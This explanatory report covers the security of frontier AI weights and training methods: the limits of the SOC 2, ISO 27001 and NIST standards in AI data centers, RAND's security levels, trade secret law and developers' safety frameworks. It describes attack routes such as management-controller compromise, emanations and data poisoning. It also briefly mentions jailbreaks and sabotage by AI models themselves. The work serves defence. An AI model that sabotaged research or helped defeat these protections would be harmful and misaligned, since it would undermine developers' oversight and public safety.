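Suppose a fictional developer, Larkfield, has a customer service platform and a separate training cluster that holds every checkpoint of its newest model. Larkfield obtains a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate that cover only the platform, and displays both badges on its website.

A regulator could learn a lot from the SOC 2 report about how carefully Larkfield runs the platform. For example, the auditor might have sampled 25 departing employees and found that Larkfield closed 24 of their accounts within a day and one after three weeks. But the cluster has its own accounts, so the regulator would not learn whether a researcher who left for a rival can still log in there.

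The ISO certificate is much shorter and mainly lists the company's name, the edition, the dates and the scope. It shows that an outside body found that Larkfield had a working process for managing risks to the platform. The regulator would need the Statement of Applicability to see which controls Larkfield left out, and Larkfield does not have to publish it. The ISO auditor may have asked how the platform connects to the cluster, but had no reason to check who can copy a checkpoint.

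Larkfield has not violated either standard, and it would comply with a law that only required developers to hold an ISO 27001 certificate. A regulator could spot the problem by asking for a list of every system that holds weights and checking whether even one is missing from both scope statements.

Bringing the cluster into scope would help only partly. Larkfield might require one manager to approve each copy of a checkpoint. The SOC 2 criteria do not specifically require a second approver, and under ISO 27001 Larkfield could accept the remaining risk. The regulator would then know that the company follows its own procedures on the cluster, but not whether those procedures would stop a corrupt manager, let alone a foreign state.

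| Standard or scheme | Scope | Assessor | Assumed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | System the company chooses | Independent accounting firm | None named; company assesses its own risks |
| ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | Boundaries the company sets | Certification body | None named; company assesses its own risks |
| NIST CSF 2.0 | Company's choice | None required | None named |
| SP 800-53 Revision 5 baselines | Each federal system; voluntary for others | Agency's assessors; none required for others | General threats; baselines don't address insiders or advanced persistent threats |
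| SP 800-171 Revision 3 | Components that hold or protect controlled information | Depends on the contract | General threats, as in the moderate baseline |
| SP 800-172 Revision 3 | Controlled information tied to critical programs or high-value assets | Depends on the contract | Advanced persistent threats |
| FedRAMP | Cloud service inside an agreed boundary | Accredited outside assessor; agency authorizes | As in the NIST baseline used |
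| CMMC | Contractor systems that handle Defense Department information | Company, accredited assessor or government team, by level | General threats; advanced persistent threats at Level 3 |
| NISPOM | Contractors with access to classified information | Usually the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | Foreign intelligence services and insiders |
| CNSSI 1253 | National security systems | Responsible agency | Advanced persistent threats and insiders |
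| Impact Level 6 | Cloud services that hold secret information | Defense Department authorizes | As in CNSSI 1253 |
| ICD 705 | Rooms for the most sensitive intelligence | Intelligence agency's accrediting official | Foreign intelligence services, including eavesdropping and physical entry |

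## Where those standards fall short in AI data centers

A developer can avoid Larkfield's mistake by including its training cluster in the scope of its certificates. The auditor then checks the right machines, but many of the controls were still designed for a different kind of data center. In a February 2026 gap analysis, the Foundation for American Innovation identified where those controls don't fit AI data centers. It considered a simple case, a site used only to train frontier models, with one owner and one user, and aimed for conclusions that apply to any chip maker's hardware.

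The analysis covers NIST's main documents, ISO 27001, SOC 2 and the control lists of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The Foundation's main finding is that the most widely used standards were not designed for AI training. It doesn't call them wrong or insufficient. They have worked well in the settings they were written for, and many of their controls remain necessary in a training site. An unofficial mapping, Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*, also suggests that existing controls remain relevant. It rates NIST's SP 800-53 as covering 198 of the Alliance's 243 AI controls fully or substantially. The ratings are the mappers' own judgment, though, and the matrix deals with AI systems in general, so it would hardly reflect the peculiarities of a training cluster.

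NIST staff broadly agree with the Foundation. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft open for comment until September 25, found no established standards, guidelines or best practices specifically for AI data center security. The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to a related project.

### Traffic inside the cluster

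Conventional data centers use firewalls and inspection devices to examine traffic entering and leaving the network, and barriers between groups of machines to stop an intruder from moving around inside. This works because most of the machines exchange little data with each other.

In training, by contrast, accelerators (the chips that do the arithmetic, mostly GPUs) each handle part of the work and have to combine their results at every step. Guo and Tomlinson describe networks that link tens of thousands of accelerators and carry this traffic in sudden bursts. Much of the traffic uses remote direct memory access, which lets one machine read or write another's memory without going through the operating system, where security software usually runs.

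According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the networks between accelerators lack the points where a company would normally inspect traffic and enforce rules. If 10,000 accelerators each have a link of 400 gigabits per second, they exchange 4 petabits per second at full load. Inspecting all of that traffic would take 4,000 devices that each handle one terabit per second. A terabyte of weights would cross one of these links in 20 seconds.

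An intruder on one machine may therefore be able to collect weights from neighboring machines unnoticed. But the intruder still has to move them out of the data center, and inspecting traffic at the network edge is as effective as before. So the lack of internal inspection probably matters more for sabotage than for theft, provided the data center has few outbound connections and their bandwidth is limited.

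Some training runs now span several sites. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which connects distant data centers with dedicated fiber to train a single model across them. Traffic that used to stay inside one building then travels long distances between sites. A rule requiring encryption in transit still applies, but the developer has to encrypt the traffic at far higher speeds than an office network requires.

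Guo and Tomlinson recommend "zero trust", an approach in which the system checks every request, including those from machines already inside the network. They write that this prevents theft of the model even if one component is compromised. That claim is too strong, because an intruder who compromises a server with weights in its memory already has the weights. Checking each exchange between accelerators would also bring back the speed problem.

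### The management plane and firmware

Each server in a cluster has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard. Administrators use it to restart the server, change its startup settings and install firmware, the built-in software that runs beneath the operating system. These controllers, together with the tools that schedule jobs and configure the network, form the management plane.

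General standards cover administrators' access. In an ordinary company, an intruder who takes over one server's controller gets one server, and the next server may be of a different make and do a different job. But a training cluster consists of thousands of nearly identical machines managed with shared tools, so the Foundation for American Innovation warns that a compromise can spread across the whole cluster. The controllers also run independently of the operating system, so an auditor who samples the operating system's logs might see nothing unusual while someone else controls the machine. Guo and Tomlinson list known weaknesses in these controllers, including leaked credentials and insecure interfaces that allow full remote access.

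The Foundation recommends treating the management plane as "Tier-0", the rank companies give to systems that control all the others. The developer would put it on an isolated network, restrict who can reach the controllers and monitor it where possible. These are established practices that a developer could follow under NIST's high baseline today, but a developer could also meet the baseline while protecting the controllers no better than the servers they control.

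The usual way to clean a compromised server is to reinstall its operating system, but malicious firmware survives that, and sometimes a disk replacement too. A cluster has firmware in its accelerators, network cards, switches and storage controllers, and if any of it is malicious, the safeguards that run on top of it may be worthless.

Standards address supply-chain risk mainly by telling buyers to set security requirements for their suppliers. This works only if the supplier wants the business enough to agree. Few companies make AI accelerators and the networking equipment that goes with them, and a vendor with more orders than it can fill can refuse to let a developer test its firmware. The developer may then pass its audit by submitting the vendor's own assurance as evidence. AI data centers also depend on some components made in China, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*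 by IAPS, an AI policy think tank. The paper recommends that governments map these dependencies and move the supply chains elsewhere.

Having few suppliers has one advantage. All the developers buy from the same vendors, so if several developers or a government insisted on the same firmware tests, nearly every cluster would benefit.

### Monitoring, shutdowns and physical access

Companies usually look for intruders by recording network traffic and running detection software on every machine. The Foundation for American Innovation thinks this may be infeasible at the data rates of a training cluster. Operators can record samples or summaries instead, but these may miss a thief who steals data slowly.

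Responding to an alarm is also harder in an AI data center. An office security team can disconnect a suspicious computer while everyone else keeps working, but in a cluster the other machines may have to wait for the missing one. Guo and Tomlinson note that a single failed node can halt a training run of several weeks. Suppose that stopping costs $5 million a day and that a one-day stop would prevent a theft. If the theft would cost the developer $500 million, the developer should stop the run when it thinks the alarm has more than a 1 percent chance of being real. If the theft would also do $2 billion of harm to others, the public would want the developer to stop at 0.2 percent. When the chance is between 0.2 and 1 percent, continuing to train is in the developer's interest but not the public's. A standard that requires only an incident response plan lets the developer choose the threshold.

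Sabotage is also easy to mistake for hardware failure. Guo and Tomlinson say that hardware in these clusters fails daily, sometimes hourly, and that some defective chips pass the manufacturer's tests and then silently produce wrong results. An engineer who finds a corrupted result will probably suspect a faulty chip first. The Foundation wants common terms for AI incidents, such as weight theft and checkpoint poisoning (tampering with a saved copy of the model), and a response plan for each. It also advises developers to plan for slow recoveries and for intruders who stay undetected for a long time.

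Guards, badges and cameras protect against people who try to walk in. A state can also interfere with the computers that run power and cooling, or pick up emanations from equipment. The Foundation considers both methods more relevant when the attacker is a state. Emanations are faint and carry little data, so an attacker is probably more likely to steal an encryption key this way than a terabyte of weights. But the key is enough if the attacker already has an encrypted copy of the weights. Shielding against emanations is well established, and it is much easier to install before the building is full of equipment.

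### One checkpoint under the high baseline

The last of the six gaps the Foundation for American Innovation identifies is that existing standards don't sufficiently cover the integrity of checkpoints or access to them. Backup rules generally favor extra copies because they make data loss less likely, but each extra copy of a model's weights is also another copy that could be stolen.

A training run produces many checkpoints. A common rule of thumb sets the time between saves at √(2dM), where d is how long a save takes and M is the average time between failures. If a save takes one minute and something fails every three hours, the cluster should save about every 19 minutes, or roughly 76 times a day. The developer will delete most of these checkpoints soon afterwards but may keep some for months to compare versions or restart from an earlier point.

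Larkfield, the fictional developer, has now adopted NIST's high baseline for its cluster. This example follows one checkpoint from late in its training run. An assessor could dispute some of the judgments below, because NIST leaves many definitions to the organization.

Before Larkfield saves a checkpoint, the baseline already requires it to document where it keeps specified types of information and who can access them. This is a good rule for checkpoints, but Larkfield decides which types to specify. If it lists customer records and forgets checkpoints, the rule won't protect the weights.

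The weights sit unencrypted in the accelerators' memory while the chips compute. The baseline calls for encrypting data in storage and in transit and for separating running programs, but it doesn't cover encrypting data while a chip is using it.

During a training run, thousands of accelerators each write their own part of the checkpoint to storage at the same time. The requirement to encrypt data in transit covers internal networks, but encrypting at this speed might slow the run. Larkfield could argue for a compensating control, such as keeping the cables inside a locked hall. Whether that is enough is open to interpretation, but it clearly isn't if the run spans two sites.

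The baseline mostly applies as written to stored weights. Larkfield has to encrypt the files, limit access to accounts that need it, log that access and check for unauthorized changes. An integrity check only detects changes made after the checkpoint was saved, so it would miss tampering during training.

**Backup.** The baseline requires Larkfield to back up its data and send copies to an alternate site. Because the high rating for theft sets the baseline, the strictest backup rules apply to the cluster even if an outage would do only moderate harm. Following these rules literally for every checkpoint would put the weights in more places. Larkfield should tailor the rules, perhaps by backing up one checkpoint a day and storing the encryption key separately.

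An engineer wants to copy the checkpoint to a research server for an experiment. The baseline requires that the engineer's account have no more access than the job needs, but it doesn't limit how much data may leave the cluster. Larkfield has to add two-person approval from NIST's full catalogue, along with an optional control that requires the organization to prevent exfiltration and test whether it can.

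**Deletion.** When Larkfield discards a drive or releases it for reuse, the rules for wiping storage media apply as written. Deleting one checkpoint is different because the drives stay in use and the storage system may have spread the file across many of them. Destroying the encryption key makes every piece unreadable, and an assessor could accept that as a reasonable interpretation of the rules. But nothing in the baseline would prove that the engineer's copy is gone too.

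The Foundation advises treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system, with strict access and integrity controls. That would settle several of the questions above but would not address the lack of encryption in memory.

### Controls without a detailed standard

Mitch and colleagues started with protecting the weights rather than the data center. They took the 126 measures that RAND's 2024 study lists for SL2 to SL4 and looked for them in five documents: SP 800-53, ISO's guidance on the controls in ISO 27001, the payment card industry's standard, and guidance from two US agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency. They published a selection of the most critical measures that lack an explicit standard. The last column below relates their selection to the Foundation's six gaps.

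| Category | Controls that lack a detailed standard | Related gap in the Foundation's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Weight storage | Training models against hostile inputs and detecting suspicious inputs and outputs; monitoring interactions with the weights; new hardware techniques such as confidential computing | Monitoring; hardware and firmware |
| Model resilience | Detecting adversarial outputs; reconstructing outputs | None |
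| Hardware | Ongoing checks for compromise on every device with access | Management plane; hardware and firmware |
| Security tooling | High-quality decoys and monitoring systems that most employees cannot reach | Monitoring |
| Assessments | Software inside the protected system that keeps trying to extract the weights; teams that periodically try to break in and take them | None |
| Company policies | Deciding which details of weight security are sensitive; vetting investors and other people with influence; putting leak prevention ahead of other goals; four independent security layers | None |

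The two lists overlap mainly in monitoring and hardware. The selection doesn't cover internal traffic or emanations, and it addresses the management plane only through its device checks. Half of its rows have no counterpart in the Foundation's analysis. The entries on outputs concern models that serve users, while the Foundation looked only at training. The entries on assessments and company policies concern people, and a better data center wouldn't help with those. A regulator who used only one of the lists would miss much of what the other covers.

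Some of the gaps in the table are smaller than they look. Mitch and colleagues didn't compare the measures with the rules for classified contractors, which already require a check on foreign ownership, or with SP 800-172, which includes decoys. They did use SP 800-53, which has the optional control on exfiltration tests, but NIST doesn't explain how to run such a test on a file of several terabytes. In these cases, drafters can adapt an existing rule by adding details specific to model weights.

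### Hardware protection for weights

A chip has to decrypt model weights to use them, and general standards do little to protect the weights while they are decrypted. The more developed remedy is confidential computing, which RAND calls for at SL4. According to Guo and Tomlinson, it keeps data in a protected area of the chip that neither the data center's operators nor the operating system can access. Vendors already sell accelerators with this feature, but Mitch and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had deployed it at the scale needed to train and serve frontier models. They expected the largest data centers to contain millions of GPUs within a few years, and they want public funding for large-scale tests. In March 2025, Anthropic asked the US government for technical standards on confidential computing.

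If it works at scale, confidential computing would make a hijacked management controller much less useful to a thief. It would also make the developer more dependent on its chip supplier, because the protected area is only as trustworthy as the supplier's design and firmware. It can't stop someone with the authority to export the weights from doing so.

The other remedy is the sealed module that RAND proposed for SL5. The open problems are making it large enough for a frontier model and strong enough for the highest security level. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the Defense Department or the largest computing providers help build prototypes.

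*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) reports how more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked areas of work. Confidential computing came fourth for importance and a tamper-proof module eighth. Neither was in the top six for cost-effectiveness, where cheaper projects such as a shared library of security guidance ranked higher. Hardware is expensive, takes a long time to develop and may not succeed, and these rankings give developers no reason to delay other work until it is ready.

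More limited sites may need no new hardware. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* argues that operators could use proven technology today to build sites that only run models, with few connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. It recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. These restrictions would be hard to accept in training, where researchers constantly change the code, or in a service with millions of customers. The research is needed most for these two uses, which are a frontier developer's main business.

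### Which shortfalls need new technology

No general standard describes certain controls in usable detail, such as inspection inside accelerator networks, encryption of weights in use across a whole cluster, and reliable ways to recognize suspicious use of the weights. Missing controls are the only shortfall that can require new technology, and some need only existing technology. For example, a developer can limit outgoing data with a slow cable. Mitch and colleagues find no consensus on best practice for limiting outgoing data, and they propose pilot programs with interim guidance. They also warn that an early standard might lock in an approach before anyone knows what works.

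Many more shortfalls come from existing controls that companies or baselines set too weakly. Such controls include two-person approval for copies, exfiltration tests, an isolated management network and shielding against emanations. Somebody has to decide to require them for weights and specify the details. The starting baseline also matters. NIST's security overlay for supercomputers, by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026), adapts 60 controls from the moderate baseline, whereas the Foundation would start from the high one. Drafts aimed at AI data centers exist, and NIST (2026) scheduled talks on several of them for a July workshop. Stricter settings still cost money and slow researchers down, which is probably a larger obstacle than drafting the requirements.

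Controls may be hardest to put into a rule when nobody can prove they are working. A developer can claim that it has four independent security layers, that its policy ranks leak prevention above other goals, or that it has deleted every old checkpoint. An assessor can look for evidence against each claim but can't easily confirm it. Guo and Tomlinson note that traditional audits rely on snapshots, while the data, models and storage in these sites keep changing. They want automated logging in real time. This helps if an intruder can't edit the logs, which is another reason to protect the management plane.

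Proving that weights are secure mostly requires better access for assessors and agreed test methods, rather than new devices. Gekker and colleagues report that specifications for top-tier red-teaming, in which a hired team attacks the system as a real adversary would, ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from the recommendation. The recommendation still seems right, because without an agreed specification, a developer that withstands two testers for a week and one that withstands twenty for six months can both say that a red team failed to steal their weights.

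## Protecting algorithmic secrets

A developer could secure every copy of its weights and still lose its methods for designing and training a model, improving it after the main training run, and running it more cheaply. RAND, which calls these methods algorithmic insights, reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are two years ahead needs an eighth as much computing power as its rivals for the same result.

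Unlike stolen weights, a stolen method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to train a model. A thief without those resources can still sell the method to a company or state that has them, and the buyer can apply it to several generations of models. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who stole the technique before its inventors published it could have made every model they trained afterward more useful.

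### Why a method is harder to guard than a file

Methods are stored in code, design documents, chat messages, experiment results and the memories of the people who worked on them. Some take tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody could memorize, but others can be explained in a few sentences. According to participants in RAND's workshop, an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of the architecture behind today's language models, could leak in a casual conversation at a party. RAND sees no strong link between how valuable a method is and how hard it is to steal.

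A glance at a screen or whiteboard may also be enough to steal an algorithmic secret. In a 2016 experiment by the Ponemon Institute, which RAND cites, testers at 46 companies tried to collect sensitive information only by looking around. They succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and 49 percent took less than 15 minutes. A training method is harder to understand at a glance than a password on a sticky note, but a rival could send someone who knows what to look for.

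A coding assistant that can read a company's entire codebase may also expose secrets by suggesting code from a project that the employee using it has no permission to open. Outsiders can work out some methods from the product itself, as they did with the general idea of models that reason before answering, and internal security can't prevent this.

### How RAND built its framework

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* follows the same steps as RAND's 2024 study of model weights. RAND consulted 20 experts, ten of them in person at a San Francisco workshop in May 2025, and interviewed eight experts individually. It also searched the literature for real cases of theft and espionage.

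The result is a list of 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as before. RAND carried over 38 of them from the weight study and added six:

- former employees
- elicitation, which means drawing secrets out of people through seemingly innocent conversation
- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance devices inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder
- poisoned training data that makes a model copy secrets to a less protected place

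The first five all depend on what a person says, shows or remembers. The experts worried most about human routes like these. They also thought even amateurs could use several of the 44 vectors, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees.

RAND then did a gap analysis. Experts judged whether attackers of each grade could use a vector and whether the proposed defenses would work, and RAND combined their answers into five-point scores for attackers and defenses, then compared the two. For example, a hypothetical attacker score of 4 and defense score of 2 would suggest that the level was too weak, while the reverse would suggest that it required more than the threat justified. RAND adjusted the levels accordingly.

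However, RAND doesn't publish these scores. The report refers readers to an appendix for the full feasibility ratings, but that appendix covers a different topic, so readers can't tell which levels needed strengthening or how far the experts disagreed. RAND also lists only one participant with expertise in AI research, so its evidence is probably better on which security measures would stop a thief than on which would slow researchers down.

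### The five insight security levels

RAND's five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) correspond to the same grades of attacker as SL1 to SL5. The levels are cumulative, and each also includes the weight protections of the matching SL, because access to the weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. A developer could therefore protect its weights at SL4 and its methods only at ISL2, but it could not reach ISL4 without also meeting SL4.

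| Level | What it adds for algorithmic secrets | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Internal test models kept off the public internet; software that detects intruders on key machines | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Sensitive research shared only with teams that need it; encrypted devices; formal exit procedures for departing staff | Minimal |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with access lists; sensitivity labels; no personal devices; screening of new hires; monitoring for unusual behavior | Noticeable |
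| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; two people needed to open the most sensitive material; travel approval; publication review; searches at the exit | Likely to reshape the organization |
| ISL5 | Staff confined to one compartment; government clearance or equivalent vetting; isolated, shielded buildings; no remote work; possibly on-site housing | Security comes before keeping systems running |

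A compartment is a body of information with its own list of people who may see it. RAND gives the example of a researcher who chooses training data and wants to know how a secret training recipe depends on that choice. In a company without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL2, the leader of the recipe team sends her a summary instead. ISL3 adds a logged channel for such transfers and an alert the first time information passes between the two compartments.

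At ISL4, two people approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden marker that would identify it if it leaked. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Staff prepare the summary in a separate building and hand it over on removable media, with two people present.

RAND calls the framework descriptive. It estimates what a developer would probably need to protect a particular secret from a particular attacker, but it doesn't specify which secrets deserve protection or rank the measures within a level. A law that required only "ISL3" would therefore be incomplete, because someone would still have to decide which methods it covered.

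### Forty researchers and one weight file

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, keeps its finished weights on one isolated cluster. It also has a training improvement that cuts computing costs by a third, and 40 researchers know how it works.

Many of the measures that protect weights also help protect the method. Encryption, strong logins and prompt software updates protect the code and documents that describe it. Background checks and insider threat programs matter even more, since one employee who knows the method can be enough for a theft. Larkfield could also require two people to approve opening the full written method.

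Limits on outgoing data do little to protect algorithmic secrets. RAND's suggested cap for a one-terabyte model would allow 260 words a second, so a thief could send a 10,000-word description of a secret method in under 40 seconds.

Tamperproof hardware is also less suited to protecting methods than weights, because the researchers who develop a method have to understand it. Larkfield could give some of the 40 a finished tool that applies the improvement without revealing how it works. The weight study's rule against keeping the file on laptops is also hard to apply to methods, because researchers write code and discuss results on their laptops. RAND thinks it may be infeasible to isolate methods completely.

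The risk of a leak depends heavily on how many people know the method. If each of the 40 people who know it has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 33 percent. With ten people it is about 10 percent. If Larkfield instead splits the method into four parts and shares each with a different group of ten, the chance that some part leaks is still 33 percent, but the chance that all four leak in the same year is below 0.01 percent. In practice the gain would be smaller, since somebody has to fit the parts together, and some methods are a single idea that nobody can divide.

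Larkfield can cut off a departing employee's access to the weights but can't remove the method from the employee's memory. If ten of the 40 employees who know the method leave each year and Larkfield replaces them, 70 people will know it after three years, including 30 who no longer work there. By then, though, others may have discovered the method or found a better one. Larkfield only has to keep its method secret while the method gives it an advantage, so protection is more practical than it looks from these numbers alone.

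### The costs of secrecy

RAND expects security and productivity to conflict more at ISL4 and ISL5 than they do when protecting weights, because the rules have to cover conversations and documents as well as a file. It doesn't estimate the costs. Experts on both sides generally agreed that strong measures were needed and expensive, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth the expense. Experts from traditional cybersecurity also doubted some of the physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, which most experts with intelligence backgrounds considered essential.

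Compartmentalization can slow research because researchers in separate compartments may repeat each other's failed experiments or miss a useful combination of ideas. A summary of the other compartment's work can be enough, as it was for the researcher choosing training data, but researchers often don't know what to ask for.

The acceptable slowdown depends on the lead a developer is protecting. Suppose it is 12 months ahead of its rivals and has a 20 percent chance each year of losing that lead to theft, an average loss of 2.4 months a year. Compartments that slow its research by 10 percent set it back 1.2 months a year, so they are worth having if they at least halve the risk. At a 20 percent slowdown, they would have to eliminate the risk to break even. These numbers are invented and exclude harm to others, but they suggest that strict rules for every method would be a mistake.

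ISL4 requires staff to get approval for international travel and to report relationships that could expose them to pressure. Many researchers would dislike these rules, and those who quit would take what they know to their next employer. A developer can reduce this problem by applying the strictest rules only to a few methods and the people who work on them. RAND also points out that security-conscious defense contractors already use measures like those in ISL3. If every developer had to follow the same rules, researchers would have less reason to move to a rival, at least within the same country.

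**Discrimination by nationality.** ISL5 restricts some methods to people within a single country's clearance system and rules out routine sharing with foreign staff. Like the citizenship rule for classified work, this would exclude many researchers who are not spies. It would also miss some spies, such as Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen, American officials with clearances whom RAND cites. Supporters can reply that a foreign government has more power over people whose families live in its territory. That risk is real, but it justifies examining individual circumstances, which a good vetting process can do without a blanket ban.

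A US developer might not be legally allowed to impose the ban. Federal law generally forbids employers from rejecting permanent residents because they aren't citizens, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship.

Reviewing papers before publication protects methods but also keeps them from people who would use them well. For example, other companies could adopt reinforcement learning from human feedback because its inventors published it. According to RAND, it is highly contested whether the spread of methods that broadly improve AI helps or harms society. This uncertainty favors reviewing papers individually over a general ban on publication.

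### What trade secret law offers

Recent AI statutes deal mainly with weights, so developers rely largely on trade secret law to protect their methods. Under US federal law, information is a trade secret only if it has economic value because others don't know it and its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. Confidentiality agreements, access limits and exit interviews help show that the owner took such measures. The measures don't have to be able to stop a foreign intelligence service, and something like ISL2 would probably be enough in many cases. The law allows rivals to discover a method independently or work it out from a product they obtained lawfully.

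The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows what the law can do after a theft. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that a San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026 of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage for taking hundreds of confidential documents on AI chip technology to build a startup in China. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* reports his lawyer's argument that the documents weren't trade secrets and that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell them. The theft convictions stood, so prosecutors don't have to wait until someone profits from a stolen secret.

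In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Prosecutors had pointed to plans to replicate Google's computing platform for China's needs and to Ding's application to a government-sponsored talent program, Business Today (2026) reports. Requiring proof of knowledge or intent makes sense for punishing an individual, but a state could benefit from a stolen method whether or not the thief intended it.

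Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison, according to The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The sentence came two and a half years after prosecutors first indicted him in March 2024 (The Washington Times, 2026). If methods keep improving at the rate RAND reports, the computing power needed for a given result falls about thirteenfold in that time, so a training method stolen at the start of that period could be obsolete before the thief is sentenced.

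Ding also took documents, which prosecutors could show a jury. A researcher who remembered a method and explained it to a new employer would leave much less evidence.

Courts can sometimes act before a secret spreads, for example by ordering a former employee not to disclose it. But the federal civil statute doesn't let a judge bar someone from taking a new job, and a judge can't set conditions on the job merely because of what the person knows. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, also voids most agreements not to work for a competitor. These rules protect workers and help ideas spread. They are also a large part of why a developer worried about departures has to limit what each researcher learns.

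Trade secret law also does not require owners to protect their secrets. A developer that posts its training recipe in an open chat channel may lose the right to sue a thief, but it faces no penalty under that law, even if a foreign military obtains the recipe.

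## What AI developers have promised and achieved

Trade secret law lets each developer decide how well to protect what it owns. Developers have published their plans in safety frameworks, which are their own policies for preventing catastrophic harm from their models. Twelve companies published one after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, and laws in California and the EU now build on these documents. Companies usually promise that if a model reaches a certain capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, they will apply stronger safeguards, including better security for the weights.

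### What five developers have promised

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on July 8. AI Lab Watch, a newsletter that tracks AI companies' safety practices, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) described the other four developers' 2025 frameworks.

| Developer | When stronger security applies | What the developer promises |
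|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Model can substantially help make chemical or biological weapons, or can automate AI research | Keep or improve its present protections, called ASL-3; for the most dangerous capabilities, it recommends roughly RAND's SL4 to the whole industry |
| OpenAI (2025) | Model reaches "High" or "Critical" capability in a tracked category | A list of security measures for High; a stricter standard for Critical, to be defined later |
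| Google DeepMind (2025) | Model reaches a "Critical Capability Level" | Recommended security in line with RAND's SL2 to SL4, depending on the capability |
| Meta (2025) | Model could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | At the highest level, access for only a small number of experts; a halt to development if safeguards fail |
| xAI (2025) | No specific capability thresholds | "Appropriate information security standards", without details of the measures |

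Google DeepMind's promises are the easiest to interpret because they use RAND's security levels (SLs), each of which corresponds to a type of attacker. The company recommends SL4 for models that do AI research with almost no human involvement and SL3 for slightly less capable ones. Neither level is meant to stop a top-priority operation by a leading state.

OpenAI doesn't say which attackers its High standard should stop. AI Lab Watch thought the measures sounded like SL2 or slightly better, but the wording is too vague to be sure. OpenAI does promise to protect models with Critical capability during development, which *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from spring 2026, considers an exception among the frameworks. Protection during development matters because a company's most dangerous models may be ones it never releases, such as copies without safety training that researchers use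 for tests. But the essay points out that OpenAI may never evaluate some of these models, so it wouldn't know they needed the extra protection.

In their 2025 frameworks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic left themselves room to do less if competitors did less. AI Lab Watch thinks SL3 or SL4 would be far too weak for models that greatly speed up AI research, but accepts that a company would fall behind if it were the only one to adopt SL5. It therefore wants each developer to state publicly what security it would adopt if it had no competitors.

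### Whom ASL-3 is meant to stop

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASL). It introduced the third level in May 2025 with its Claude Opus 4 model, as Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains. The security part of ASL-3 was supposed to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". According to AI Lab Watch, Anthropic excluded:

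- state programs that specifically target the company, for example with new combinations of attacks or by compromising an insider
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can develop such attacks themselves
- insiders who can request access to systems that process the weights

Despite the similar name, ASL-3 therefore promises less than RAND's SL3, which should stop insiders.

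Anthropic's policy originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). On May 14, 2025, the company extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. AI Lab Watch charges that Anthropic made the change at the last minute, presumably because it was about to be bound by the old standard and couldn't meet it. AI Lab Watch adds that many outsiders can hack an employee's account, so a company vulnerable to many of its insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders.

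Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. It argued that the danger from weapons-related models comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It considered this more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of prompting the model that defeats its safeguards) than through theft, and thought the few employees able to steal the weights hardly changed the risk. For models that automate AI research, it was mainly worried about sabotage by the models themselves.

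The critics are right that Anthropic changed the standard in the same month it began to apply it, but they are guessing about its motive. Anthropic's argument is a reasonable way to set priorities, because a jailbreak takes far less effort than a theft. But Anthropic underrates what one thief can do, since an employee who steals the weights can post them online and give large numbers of people a model without safeguards.

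Another critic argued on an online forum that Anthropic had promised to protect its model weights from people at the cloud companies that run its models, and wasn't doing so. A senior executive at Amazon, for instance, might decide to take a copy. This complaint depends partly on whether such an executive counts as one of the excluded insiders.

Despite the exclusion, Anthropic's non-binding list of planned ASL-3 controls, published in October 2024, includes many that would hinder a dishonest employee. Staff would get only temporary access to the weights, after giving a reason and getting a colleague's approval. Researchers would use tools that don't expose the weights, and the company would plant fake weights to catch intruders. Anthropic also planned to align its risk management with ISO 27001.

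### What version 3 changed

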